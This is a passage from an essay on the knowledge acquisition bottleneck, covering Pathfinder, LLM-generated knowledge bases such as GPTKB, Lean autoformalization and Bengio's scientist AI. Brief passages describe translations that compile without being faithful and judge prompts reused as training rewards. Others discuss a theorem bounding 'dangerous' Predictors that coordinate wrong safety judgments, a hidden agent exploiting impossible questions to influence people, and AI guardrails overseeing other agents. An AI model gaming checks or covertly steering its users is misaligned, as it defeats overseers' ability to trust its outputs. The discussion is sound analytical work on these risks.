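Heckerman recalls in *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that even the early version of Pathfinder, which treated features as independent, worked so well that he, Horvitz and Nathwani founded a company, Intellipath, to build similar systems for every type of tissue. But neither Pathfinder nor QMR-DT became a standard part of medical practice, and their developers' accounts suggest several reasons.

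Pathfinder needed a person to recognise the features, a skill that nonspecialists lacked. Heckerman's team provided a library of over 4,000 images to help, but users still had to compare them with the sample.

Pathologists normally tell the patient's doctor which disease the patient has, but Heckerman didn't let Pathfinder choose when several diseases remained possible, because the best choice depends on how a particular patient feels about the risks of treatment. He hoped that doctors would start to exchange probabilities and decide with the patient. The program would therefore be most useful only after doctors had changed how they worked.

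Each new field would also have needed an expert as patient as Nathwani, and then someone to keep the numbers up to date. QMR-DT covered far more of medicine, but it was slowest on the complicated cases where a doctor would most want help. A study showing that a program agrees with its own expert gives a hospital little reason to buy it. Heckerman's group planned to compare pathologists with and without access to Pathfinder, which would have been much better evidence.

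### Asking a language model for the numbers

Some researchers now ask language models for the numbers that Nathwani supplied by hand. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) examines using language models to fill in a network's probability tables. *ANCHOR* (2026) also builds a new network for each situation.

*ANCHOR* uses two kinds of model. One treats all the factors that bear on an outcome as independent, as Pathfinder III did. The other adds unobserved variables to represent connections between the factors, which is meant to prevent double counting. In both, the program gets each conditional probability directly from a language model, then calculates the answer by the ordinary rules of probability. It also smooths the language model's probabilities, which usually moves them away from 0 and 1 and would have prevented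 many of Pathfinder II's wrong diagnoses.

A language model could remove much of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck by supplying the probabilities. At one second per question, it could supply Pathfinder IV's 13,736 probabilities in under four hours, without a pathologist. But fast answers aren't necessarily accurate, and the network would still need the right arrows. Exact calculation would also be no easier, because the number of terms in Quickscore doesn't depend on the source of the probabilities.

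A network filled in by a language model might be harder to correct. When Nathwani disagreed with one of Pathfinder's diagnoses, he and Heckerman could usually find the probability responsible and fix it, because he knew roughly what it should have been. An engineer could find the responsible probability in the language model's network just as easily, but she would need someone like Nathwani to tell her it was wrong.

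## Knowledge bases written by language models

A language model can supply a knowledge base's statements as well as its probabilities, and much faster than a knowledge engineer can. Whether this removes the knowledge acquisition bottleneck depends on which part of the engineer's work was slow. To put "mayonnaise contains raw egg" into the leftovers program, someone had to think of the statement, write it in the program's formal language, check that it was true and make sure it fitted the rest of the knowledge base. Language models have made the first of these tasks much easier, but have helped less with the other three.

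### From volunteers to GPTKB

Researchers were looking for cheaper ways to write knowledge bases long before they had language models. Open Mind Common Sense, which began at the MIT Media Lab around 2000, let volunteers type everyday facts into a website in ordinary English. Much of what they wrote went into ConceptNet, a network of concepts joined by relations such as "used for". NELL (Never-Ending Language Learner), a program that Carnegie Mellon University started in 2010, extracted about 12 million assertions from web pages. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) conclude that knowledge bases extracted from text in this way were much less accurate than the facts researchers can now get from a language model.

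Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, used a language model as the only source. Their knowledge base, GPTKB, stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). They built it as follows:

1. Prompt the model to list everything it knows about one subject, as triples.
2. Prompt it again to pick out the objects that are names, such as MIT, as opposed to plain values such as dates.
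3. Use each new name as a subject and repeat.
4. At the end, merge relations and classes whose names mean nearly the same, such as "isA" and "instanceOf".

The process started from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined linked documents in 1945, and reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. The researchers stopped it after ten rounds. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describe two more versions, which the researchers built later with newer models. For each version, another program compared 1,000 sampled triples with web search results, and the last three rows of the table show the results.

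| | GPTKB (2024) | GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPTKB 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main language model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Subjects | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Fees for using the model | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible | 61% | 5% | 5.5% |
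| Implausible or false | 8% | 19.5% | 1.7% |

The share of true triples rose with each version, but the share of false ones more than doubled before it fell. This is probably because the first judging program labelled many triples "plausible" that the second would have labelled true or false, since a better model is unlikely to have made that many more mistakes. The result for version 2.0 is more convincing because a person also judged 200 of its triples and found 94.5 percent true. Even so, in a trial that left out the descriptions of subjects, only 83.5 percent of GPT-5.1's triples were true.

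The number of facts a model appears to contain also depends on the prompt, and it varies when the same request is repeated. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reprints the GPTKB prompt, which suggests 50 to 100 or more facts for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In the first GPTKB, 860,000 subjects had 10 triples and 66,000 had 50, so the model may have been matching the numbers in the prompt. When Hu and colleagues repeated the request for Vannevar Bush 100 times, about half the runs returned around 21 triples and about a third returned around 38. Even the shorter lists shared only about two-thirds of their triples word for word.

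### What Cyc's seven dollars bought

GPTKB 2.0 cost about $0.00018 per triple, whereas Cyc cost just under $7 per assertion, roughly 37,000 times as much. But most of Cyc's assertions took more thought than a simple fact such as a birthplace. The simple facts in Cycorp's terrorism database, which took about 36 seconds each, are a fairer comparison. At a hypothetical $100,000 a year, each would have cost 50 cents, about 2,700 times as much as a GPTKB triple.

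The fees also exclude the researchers' time. If they spent three person-years on 2.0 at the same salary (an invented figure), each triple would have cost about 0.8 cents. That is still less than Paulheim (2018) estimated in *How much is a triple?*, which put the cost per triple at $2 to $6 for knowledge bases written by hand and 1 to 15 cents for those built by earlier programs.

None of this shows that a model could write the contents of Cyc at GPTKB's price. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains how Cycorp's staff found things to write. They took a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked how a reader knows whose head it is, which gave them "horses have heads" and "barns don't have heads". They generalised the first as far as they safely could, to "animals have heads", and added that an animal normally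 has one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it.

GPTKB contains almost no common-sense knowledge, because its method follows only names. It can get from Vannevar Bush to Kyoto, but it doesn't go on to horses or mayonnaise. Someone could prompt a language model for general rules instead, and these would be just as cheap to generate. They would be harder to check, though, because a search engine can confirm where Bush was born more easily than it can confirm that animals don't share heads.

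### A date that touches a blue object

Writing a triple takes little skill because the form has only three places, but facts with more parts don't fit. GPTKB 2.0 records that Chemnitz is 75 kilometres from Dresden with the relation "distanceToDresden", which a program searching for the relation "distance" would miss. This is one reason GPTKB 2.0 has 207,633 relations. Cyc's developers had the same trouble with "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" and switched from frames to logic because of it.

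Richer languages are harder to write. Lenat and Marcus report that someone asked GPT-3 to translate a question into CycL, Cyc's language. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a particular date in 2022. The output looked nearly right and briefly amazed Cyc's developers, until they noticed that it had the date touching the object. It also left out "you" and got several relations wrong.

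GPT-3 is now several generations old. The best recent evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers use models to translate English statements into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A Lean file compiles if its terms have definitions, its statements are well formed and its proofs are valid, but compiling doesn't show that a statement means the same thing as the English original.

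*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how often translations compile without being faithful. It counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models from different companies each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for meaning. Across the systems tested, the gap between the share of translations that compiled and the share that were faithful ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. The largest gap belonged to an agent that could use tools, including feedback from Lean. It got 87.2 percent of the statements to compile, but only 57.7 percent were faithful, so about a third of the translations that compiled failed the test.

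Most of the agent's improvement in compiling came from Lean's feedback, but nearly half of that improvement came from statements that failed the test of meaning. This isn't very surprising, since an easy way to get rid of an error in a badly formed statement is to state something else.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) lists some ways in which a file can compile without containing the theorem:

- It can be empty.
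- It can define an important term as simply "True". One file did this with congruent numbers, which are the possible areas of right-angled triangles whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions.
- It can define the term correctly but omit the theorem.
- It can put Lean's placeholder for unfinished work inside a definition, where a simple check may miss it.
- It can state only half of the theorem.

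Someone could catch most of these by reading the file. Missing assumptions are much harder to notice. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (An interval that includes its endpoints is a typical compact set.) One Lean version says, in symbols:

$$\forall K\,\forall f\,\bigl(\text{compact}(K) \land \text{continuous}(f,K) \rightarrow \exists x \in K\;\forall y \in K\;\; f(y) \le f(x)\bigr)$$

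This formula is false, although it looks like an exact translation. The empty set is compact, and every function on it is continuous, so the formula implies that the empty set has a member *x*. The correct version adds the condition that *K* isn't empty. In a pilot study of graduate-level analysis, the same paper found that 19 percent of translations by a leading system changed the meaning.

The English sentence doesn't mention the empty set either. Mathematicians leave the condition out because they all know it applies. A good translator therefore has to know the subject well enough to add what is missing from the text. Halo's engineers had the same problem with chemistry.

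In Lean, someone would probably discover this mistake when they failed to prove the false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous there, because it is easy to prove. An ordinary knowledge base lacks this check, since people enter assertions without proving them. If an engineer entered the false formula, it would contradict the fact that the empty set has no members. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, including that the potato salad is safe.

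### Judging a translation

Researchers measure the faithfulness of a translation by comparing it with one that an expert wrote, asking people to read it, or having a program try to prove that two versions are equivalent. Expert translations are expensive, though, and new statements don't have them.

Another method is to translate the formal version back into English and compare it with the original. This would do badly on the example above, because the false formula translates back into exactly the sentence the mathematician wrote, while the translation of the correct one has an extra condition about empty sets.

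Many researchers therefore use language models as judges, and these judges need careful instructions. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A judge might reject any statement that uses this subtraction, but *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) tells its judge to look at the context. If *n* is odd, *n*² is at least 1, so Lean gives the correct value for *n*² − 1. If *n* could be 0, Lean would give 0 instead of −1 in that case, which might change the meaning of the statement.

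A judge's scores can also become a training target, as in *MathForm* (2026), which uses a single judging prompt to select training data, reward the model during training and evaluate the result. If judging with that prompt tends to leave missing conditions undetected, training can reward translations that lack them, and the final score will also be too high. *Beyond Compilation* uses two judges from different companies, which is a sensible precaution, although both could still miss the same mistake.

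These results all concern mathematics, where definitions are unusually precise and a compiler rejects malformed statements. Everyday English might be easier for a model in some ways, because the sentences are simpler, but it would be harder to judge whether "birds fly" had become the right default with the right exceptions.

### Munich the city and *Munich* the film

The first two versions of GPTKB identified things by name, so a thing with several names could get several entries. The first version had separate entries for "Elbe", "Elbe River", "River Elbe" and "The Elbe River", and some of them gave the river's length as 1,094 kilometres while others gave 1,091. Different things with the same name, such as the city of Munich and Steven Spielberg's film *Munich*, were merged into one entry.

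GPTKB 2.0 gives each thing a number and a short description. Suppose the model produces the triple (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich). The program retrieves the five most similar names already in the knowledge base, with their descriptions, and a language model decides whether the new Munich is one of them. Amalric is an actor, so this Munich can't be the capital of Bavaria, and the program creates a new entry for the film.

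This helped a lot. Hu and colleagues compared 2.0 with a version that used names alone. The eurozone had 365 members in that version and has 30 in 2.0, much closer to the true figure of 21. But when they checked 100 cases in which the program had matched a new name to an existing thing, 9 were wrong. They also looked for duplicates of 100 randomly chosen things and found them for 5. At that rate, about 80,000 of the 1.6 million things in 2.0 have a duplicate.

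Deciding whether entries refer to the same thing also slowed the work. If the program processes two triples about the same new thing at once, neither check finds an existing entry, so it creates two. It therefore has to postpone some decisions until it has made others. GPTKB 2.0 took nearly four times as long as v1.5 and produced less than half as many triples. The two versions used different models, which probably explains some of the difference, but Hu and colleagues estimate that a simple one-at-a-time method would have taken about a year.

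### Half a marriage

Even perfect identification wouldn't make the triples agree. The first GPTKB had 318,000 triples about spouses, but only 8,000 of them had a matching triple in the other direction. In v1.5, 16 percent had a match. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 of v1.5's spouse triples without a match and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing triple. It gave the right spouse in 9 cases, no answer in 13 and a wrong answer in 78.

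A knowledge engineer could add the missing reverse triples with one rule: if *x* is married to *y*, then *y* is married to *x*. In the first GPTKB, that rule would add about 310,000 triples. This is why Lenat called the number of assertions a red herring. The rule would also add a second false triple for each false marriage recorded in only one direction.

Rules are also risky when relations are ambiguous. The program that cleaned up v1.5 merged "founder" with "founder of", so the knowledge base no longer recorded which entity founded the other. For "children", some triples gave names and others gave a number. An inference engine that combines thousands of triples can't guess which meaning is intended, as a person reading one usually can.

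*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) proposes to enforce agreement among probabilities. Every cup is a container, so "this is a container" must be at least as probable as "this is a cup". If a camera's software gives 0.6 for container and 0.9 for cup, a program can replace them with the nearest pair that obeys the rule, which is 0.75 for both if distance is measured by squared differences.

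This repair reduces the total squared error whatever the object turns out to be. But if the object is a football, the program is confidently wrong even though its numbers are now consistent with each other. Soru also acknowledges that exact calculation becomes intractable in general, as it did for QMR-DT, and that a language model's confidence can change when someone rewords the question.

### Whether to write it down at all

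Lenat and Marcus wanted Cyc and language models to correct each other. They suggested five ways to combine them:

1. Cyc could help to catch false statements in a language model's output.
2. Cyc could generate millions or billions of commonsense statements for training language models.
3. A language model could translate text into rough CycL, and Cyc could clean up the result and add it to the knowledge base.
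4. Cyc could derive new consequences from a conversation, and the language model could put them into English.
5. Cyc could supply explanations and sources for a language model's conclusions.

The third might have removed the bottleneck. Cyc's engine would check whether it could already prove or disprove each new statement. But the engine can disprove only statements that conflict with what Cyc already contains, and Cyc most needed statements it didn't have. The engine could reject the claim that a barn has a head, but it would miss a wrong length for the Elbe unless Cyc already contained the right one.

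The Cleveland Clinic project offers better support for the fifth. Researchers there had found correlations, many of them spurious, between genetic mutations and diseases. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain a correlation, such as one between a mutation and early osteoporosis. Some chains implied something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D, so the researchers could test the explanation against the patients' records. Like the account of the clinic's other work, this one comes from the Cyc project itself.

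*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) agrees that language models need a partner that reasons explicitly, but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), Chaudhri, who had worked on AURA, and colleagues including Baru, Forbus and Lifschitz call for an open resource. They argue that AI still lacks a general, widely available source of knowledge that people can verify. They suggest, among other things, an open framework for building modules of knowledge and using them in practical applications. This would avoid Cyc's secrecy, and the applications would give the modules the public tests that Cyc never had. It is still only a proposal, and different teams' modules would have to agree on questions such as whether a statue and the clay it is made of are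 the same object.

Many machine learning researchers see no need for an explicit knowledge base. They can point out that Aristo passed its exam only after it switched to language models, and that language models learned to read without Cyc. A knowledge base drawn from a model is also only a partial copy of what the model can already use. GPTKB 2.0 won't include anything that happened after GPT-5.1's training unless someone updates or rebuilds it. Its developers describe it as an approximation of the model's beliefs. Such an approximation is useful for studying the model, but that doesn't show that the model needs it.

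Soru takes the opposite view, that language models can't reach superhuman intelligence unless they organise knowledge as statements with probabilities. One of his examples is a person who wants to wash a car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. He says leading models often answer "walk", whereas a few triples make it obvious that the car has to be at the car wash. But somebody who already knew the answer wrote those triples so, like the repairs to the Yale shooting problem, they don't show how a program would find the relevant facts by itself. Soru says what would prove him wrong, such as a language model whose probabilities stayed coherent when someone reworded or translated a question.

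The better argument for writing knowledge down is that people can inspect it. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes a website where anyone can look up the triples GPT-5.1 produced and see how the program grouped names. But deleting a false triple from the site doesn't change the model, which could produce it again.

### A sixth of a second to write, a minute to check

GPTKB 2.0 produced about six triples per second. If a person could check one per minute, which is an optimistic guess, checking all 38.4 million would take about 320 person-years. At $100,000 a year, that would cost $32 million, more than 4,500 times the cost of producing the triples.

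Models could do the checking too, but their record is mixed. For version 2.0, the automated judge called 0.5 percent of triples false and the human judge called 2 percent false. For version 1.5, the automated judge called more triples false than people did, 19.5 percent against 14 percent. The samples were small (2 percent of 200 triples is only four), so some of these differences may be chance. But across all of version 2.0, 0.5 percent is about 190,000 false triples and 2 percent is about 770,000.

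Checking also gets harder as the triples become more accurate. Suppose that 20 triples in 1,000 are false, and that an automated checker catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly rejects 5 percent of the true ones (both rates are invented). It rejects 18 false triples and 49 true ones. Someone then has to review all 67 to find the 18 false ones, and the two that the checker missed remain in the knowledge base.

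The mistakes are also hard to spot. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples from v1.5 that they couldn't verify. In 32 of them, the object was wrong but usually closely related to the right one. For example, one triple named William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley did represent Ohio in Congress, but he died in 1901.

Exam scores don't reveal this problem. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, but only about 75 percent of the facts it produced for GPTKB v1.5 were true. GPTKB took its subjects from the model's own answers, so it covers subjects that few people would have thought to put on an exam.

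How accurate a knowledge base must be depends on how a program uses its statements. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) had language models write small expert systems of nearly 300 lines each. It checked random samples of ten lines against reference works and tested whether accuracy exceeded 80 percent. A system that only just passed would have about 60 false lines. At that accuracy, if an answer needed five independent facts, all five would be right only about a third of the time. Such a knowledge base would have been of little use to the developers of MYCIN.

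GPTKB 2.0's 94.5 percent is much better, but about a quarter of the time the same five-step answer would still rest on at least one triple not known to be true. The triples also have no sources attached, so a user who doubts one has to search for evidence from scratch. Cycorp's process was slow, but people checked every assertion before it was added.

Checking is therefore now the bottleneck, and it accounts for much of the remaining difficulty in the other steps. Translating a statement into Lean is easy, but someone has to confirm that the translation means the same as the English. An engine can find that two triples give different lengths for the Elbe, but someone still has to find out how long the river is. A model with a search engine can probably do most of the checking for facts about rivers. The general rules that Cyc's staff wrote often can't be looked up, and the only known test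 is to ask people whether they can think of an exception.

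## Which of these failures a scientist AI would inherit

Some of the earlier failures happened because people had to write every statement, and others because large sets of statements are hard to use no matter who writes them. The scientist AI, Bengio's proposed system for explaining observations without pursuing goals, would not need people to write its statements. Which failures it would inherit depends on how it finds and uses its theories.

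### From observations to an explanation

Nobody could list every possible theory of why guests fell ill at a picnic, so the system would sample theories. In the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, a neural network writes out a theory, whose score is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Turning that score into a probability would require the scores of all possible theories, but training needs only the ratios between scores. If one theory scores 0.06 and another 0.02, training adjusts the network until it writes the first three times as often as the second. The proposal suggests using a family of training methods called GFlowNets, but acknowledges that researchers had tried them only on short theories in narrow subjects, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

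Answering most questions takes inference as well as a theory. A theory of the weather may give the probability that grass is wet if it rains, but someone who sees wet grass wants the probability that it rained. That depends on every other way the grass could have got wet, including sprinklers that nobody mentioned. A second network, the inference machine, would learn to estimate such answers, largely from artificial cases generated with the sampled theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code. Perfect play is out of reach, but a program can use the rules to generate as many practice games as it needs. They therefore expect the inference machine to improve with more computing power even without more real-world data.

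A user who doubts an answer could question the system one step at a time and dispute any of its replies. Suppose it gives a 0.8 probability that the potato salad is unsafe, because bacteria have probably multiplied in it. The user can ask why, learn that the salad stood in the sun for three hours, and then ask for evidence that it was there that long.

The inference machine's quick estimates are harder to question. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges its movement by intuition and may be unable to explain that judgment. They expect these estimates to be mostly uninterpretable but often more precise than the system's explanations.

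### A theorem but no working system

In July 2026, Bengio's non-profit LawZero released the paper that replaced sampled theories with an Explainer, which proposes relevant statements, and a Predictor, which gives their probabilities. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls it a new mathematical framework. The paper contains definitions, proofs and informal arguments, but no experiments with a trained Predictor. The 2025 proposal had included a short-term plan to build on existing language models. The 2026 Predictor doesn't start from a language model, although Bengio and colleagues think experiments that did start from one could provide evidence for the approach.

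The paper's central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm by repeatedly underestimating danger. Suppose we sort all possible Predictors into groups by how well they meet the training objective. Bengio and colleagues argue that only a tiny fraction of each group is dangerous, because causing the harm would take many wrong safety judgments that fit together. According to the theorem, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest of these fractions multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase it. Nobody can calculate either number directly.

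They imagine a chatbot that harms 100 users after the Predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They say this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But mistakes caused by ordinary ignorance are far from independent. For example, a system that doesn't know cooked potatoes spoil will underestimate the danger of potato salad at every summer picnic.

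The theorem doesn't cover this. It measures danger by the posterior, so if the posterior contains the same gap, the Predictor's answer doesn't count as a mistake. Bengio and colleagues treat as a separate question whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards, and they also exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by limited data or computing power. The failures of expert systems were honest mistakes, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a scientist AI to avoid them. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the scientist AI a supervisory role, such as forecasting the effects of a software patch that an AI agent wants to install, but adds independent verification and operational controls.

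*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes NEO, a small system that learns theories from pairs of observations taken before and after a change. NEO finds a short program that turns the first observation into the second, and the researchers test that program on a different starting observation that went through the same hidden change. They report that NEO can combine learned operations in new ways, including in programs longer than any in its training. This is evidence that a network can learn reusable explanations without anyone writing them, but the explanations are sequences of simple operations, much narrower than theories about food poisoning.

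### Eight failures compared

| Failure | Main cause in the older systems | Would a scientist AI have the same cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Authoring cost | People had to think of, write and check each statement | Not for writing, but still for checking |
| Brittleness | Nobody recorded the conditions a rule depended on | Yes, unless the system finds a theory that includes them |
| Interacting statements | The effect of one rule depended on many others | Yes, though each theory would be smaller |
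| Upkeep | Facts changed, and nobody could see what depended on them | Partly, because retraining replaces editing |
| Contradiction | People entered statements without their contexts | Much less in the data, but still in questions |
| Clashing categories | Each team chose its own basic terms | Partly, because theories still need a vocabulary |
| Costly inference | The number of combinations grew exponentially | Yes, and a network would approximate the answer |
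| Missing reasons | Associations were enough for ordinary cases | Yes, if the training data are too narrow |

### Reading 30 million statements

The scientist AI's clearest advantage is that nobody has to write its theories by hand. Bengio and colleagues argue that describing how the world works takes much less information than answering questions about it, so the system might need less data than a language model. Cyc's history gives some reason to doubt this, because much of common sense never appears in print. But a scientist AI could also learn from measurements, which Cyc's staff couldn't simply feed into their program.

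Checking is harder to avoid. If a scientist AI printed a world model with 30 million statements, about the size of Cyc's knowledge base, reading it at one minute per statement would take 500,000 hours, or 250 person-years. Even a highly accurate model would need checking. If a million statements each have a correctly estimated 99.9 percent probability of being true, about 1,000 are false.

Sampling can measure the error rate in much less time. Someone who spends 50 hours checking 3,000 random statements and finds no mistakes can be about 95 percent confident that no more than one in 1,000 is false. But this wouldn't identify any of the false statements, and a few of them might matter far more than the rest.

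The best reply is that nobody needs to read everything. A doctor could read only the dozen statements behind an answer about her patient. This is a good way to check one decision, especially if she knows the subject. It is less useful when the system acts as a guardrail, approving thousands of another AI's actions each day, because nobody would read most of the explanations.

### The January picnic

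The leftovers program gave bad advice in January because its two-hour rule had no condition about temperature. A scientist AI could do better without knowing the right rule in advance. Suppose it has two theories: that perishable food becomes unsafe after three hours out of the refrigerator, or that it does so only after three hours in a warm place. If all its evidence comes from heated kitchens, both theories predict the same results, so it can't tell from that evidence which is right.

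Suppose a theory that omits temperature gives a 0.9 probability that the frozen salad is unsafe, and one that includes it gives 0.02. If the theories are equally probable, the average is 0.46, so the user can see that the system is unsure. This visible uncertainty is the strongest reason to expect a scientist AI to be less brittle than an expert system.

However, the preference for short theories can remove this warning. If adding temperature makes a theory five bits longer, its prior is 32 times smaller. The average then rises to about 0.87, and the system again gives fairly confident bad advice. The longer theory can overcome its smaller prior if the data include refrigerators, freezers and winter markets, since one statement about cold would explain evidence from all of them. But the conditions that expert systems left out were often ones their authors had no reason to vary.

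### Certain of the wrong theory

Bengio and colleagues can reply that a posterior shows where its predictions are uncertain, but it does so only when the theories under consideration make different predictions. In the January example they do, because one of the theories includes temperature. If every theory is wrong in the same way, they all make the same wrong prediction, and averaging them gives that prediction with high confidence.

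More evidence doesn't necessarily help. Suppose 100 guests eat from a bowl and 50 fall ill. The system has found only two theories, one under which each guest has a 0.3 probability of falling ill, and one under which the probability is 0.8. It treats the guests as independent and starts with equal probabilities for the theories. Bayes' rule gives:

$$\frac{P(T_{0.3} \mid D)}{P(T_{0.8} \mid D)} = \frac{0.3^{50} \times 0.7^{50}}{0.8^{50} \times 0.2^{50}} \approx 800{,}000$$

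The system now gives the first theory a probability close to 1 and predicts that the next guest has a 0.3 probability of falling ill, although half of the guests so far have fallen ill. After 20 guests, 10 of them ill, the odds in favor of that theory would have been 15 to 1, so the extra evidence has raised the probability the system gives to a wrong theory.

This happens because the posterior probabilities of the candidate theories have to add up to 1. Bayes' rule compares the candidates with one another, so a theory that predicts badly can still get nearly all the probability if its rivals predict worse. The winning theory gave exactly 50 illnesses a probability of about 1 in 77,000. Comparing its predictions with the results would reveal the problem, but the posterior alone doesn't show it.

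The 2026 paper avoids the problem in principle by requiring that at least one correct causal model is among the possible theories. To help meet this requirement, Bengio and colleagues allow theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or code, which should be able to express any known scientific model. They acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong if the requirement isn't met.

Even if a correct theory is possible, the network still has to find it. Bengio and colleagues (2025) compare the search to a visually impaired person looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, which would at least stop it from overlooking what people have already proposed. They also suggest confidence intervals for the network's approximation errors, but an interval calculated from the theories it has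 found may not reveal that it has missed one. Cyc and Project Halo both struggled with knowledge that nobody had thought worth writing down, so a library of published theories might have the same gaps.

### Small theories and long arguments

XCON had 6,200 rules, and an engineer who added one could unknowingly stop another from working. A sampled theory would be much smaller. One with 50 statements would contain 1,225 pairs of statements, compared with 19.2 million pairs of rules in XCON. Sampled theories are also alternatives, so they don't have to agree with each other. The spoiled-salad theory and the virus theory can contradict each other without that being a fault in the system.

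This is a good reply to the worry that one enormous knowledge base must be consistent throughout, but it works less well for questions that involve several subjects. To advise whether to cancel the picnic, the system might have to combine theories about food, weather and the guests' allergies. The combined theory is larger, and each part may depend on assumptions that the others violate. The answers also have to be consistent with one another, even if the theories aren't. For example, the probability that the salad is unsafe can't be higher than the probability that at least one dish is unsafe.

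*Latent Coherence*, by Peter Potash, tested how well current language models meet a requirement of this kind. Each of seven models received records such as a news source's past accuracy. In separate prompts, the model gave the probability of a claim directly and the probabilities needed to calculate it by averaging over whether the source was careful. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated probabilities differed by less than two percentage points on average. In the test's invented cases, every model was nearly consistent when the records stated all the numbers.

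The differences were larger when several linked claims all had to be true and the records described reliability only in words. On those questions, the average difference was equivalent to a change from 50 to about 65 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 50 to 69 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5.

A scientist AI is also meant to correct unreliable quick answers by averaging over explanations, but the results were mixed. Among questions where the average and the direct answer differed greatly, Gemini's average was closer to the truth in 64 percent of cases. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answers were more accurate overall. None of these models had the training Bengio and colleagues propose, which penalises such inconsistencies, so a scientist AI might do better. The results suggest that averaging helps only if the probabilities that go into it are good. Larger differences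 went with larger errors in all seven models, so a scientist AI could treat a large difference as a warning even when nobody knows the right answer.

Even a small theory can support a long argument. If an argument has 50 steps, and each has a probability of 0.99 given the ones before it, the probability that they all hold is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. A scientist AI could report this lower probability, but it is very sensitive to the probability of each step. If each step's true probability is 0.98, the total falls to about 0.36, and few people could tell by reading a step whether its probability is 0.98 or 0.99.

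### Retraining instead of editing

When a DEC product changed, an engineer had to find the affected rules and edit them. In the 2026 design, new observations go into the dataset for the next training run. If training works as intended, it recalculates everything that depends on them. If a laboratory admits it tested the wrong dish, an engineer can remove the bad record and train again from the remaining evidence.

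Small changes might not require retraining. The Predictor estimates the probability of an answer given some context, so a user could add "the new adaptor has a built-in regulator" to the question. That would be much easier than editing XCON's rules. But the user would have to know that the fact is new and relevant, and someone would have to add it to every question until the next training run.

Retraining also makes it harder to correct a known mistake. The cook who objected to the rule about mayonnaise would have to supply evidence and hope that training changed the right belief. After each training run, an engineer would have to check whether answers on other subjects had got worse, which could be as hard as finding a distant effect in XCON.

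The 2026 paper also requires that future events follow causal mechanisms already at work in the past. This is reasonable for food spoilage but a stronger assumption for a company's ordering rules, which a manager can change overnight. A deeper theory about why managers change rules might still hold.

### Claims and impossible questions

Cyc's developers used separate contexts so that "vampires exist" could be true in a novel and false in zoology. The scientist AI's dataset would instead record who made each claim. "Bram Stoker wrote that Dracula is a vampire" and "a zoologist wrote that vampires don't exist" are both true, so they don't contradict each other. The Predictor would separately estimate the probability that what each of them wrote is true.

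This should remove many of the contradictions that come from copying people's statements into one store. It is also easier than choosing among thousands of microtheories, because a document usually names its author and date. Sorting mistakes would still matter, because the system treats direct measurements as true. If two faulty thermometers gave incompatible temperatures for the same bowl, and the sorting step recorded both as facts about the bowl instead of as readings, no theory could explain both.

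Questions can also contain contradictions. The probability of an answer given some information is a ratio:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \text{ and } Y)}{P(X)}$$

If the information *X* is impossible, the ratio's numerator and denominator are both zero, so the ratio is undefined and training can't favour any particular answer. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare this to the principle of explosion, by which a contradiction proves anything. They worry that a hidden agent could use this freedom to influence people, so they want to ensure that questions are consistent.

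It is easy to recognise that "the salad is both frozen and boiling" describes an impossible situation. It is much harder with a ten-page description of a proposed action, where an impossibility might appear only after someone combines details from several pages. No program can detect every inconsistency among statements written in a language as rich as the one Cyc's developers used. The scientist AI would therefore need to recognise most questions about impossible situations without being able to prove that it had found them all.

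### A word that costs ten bits

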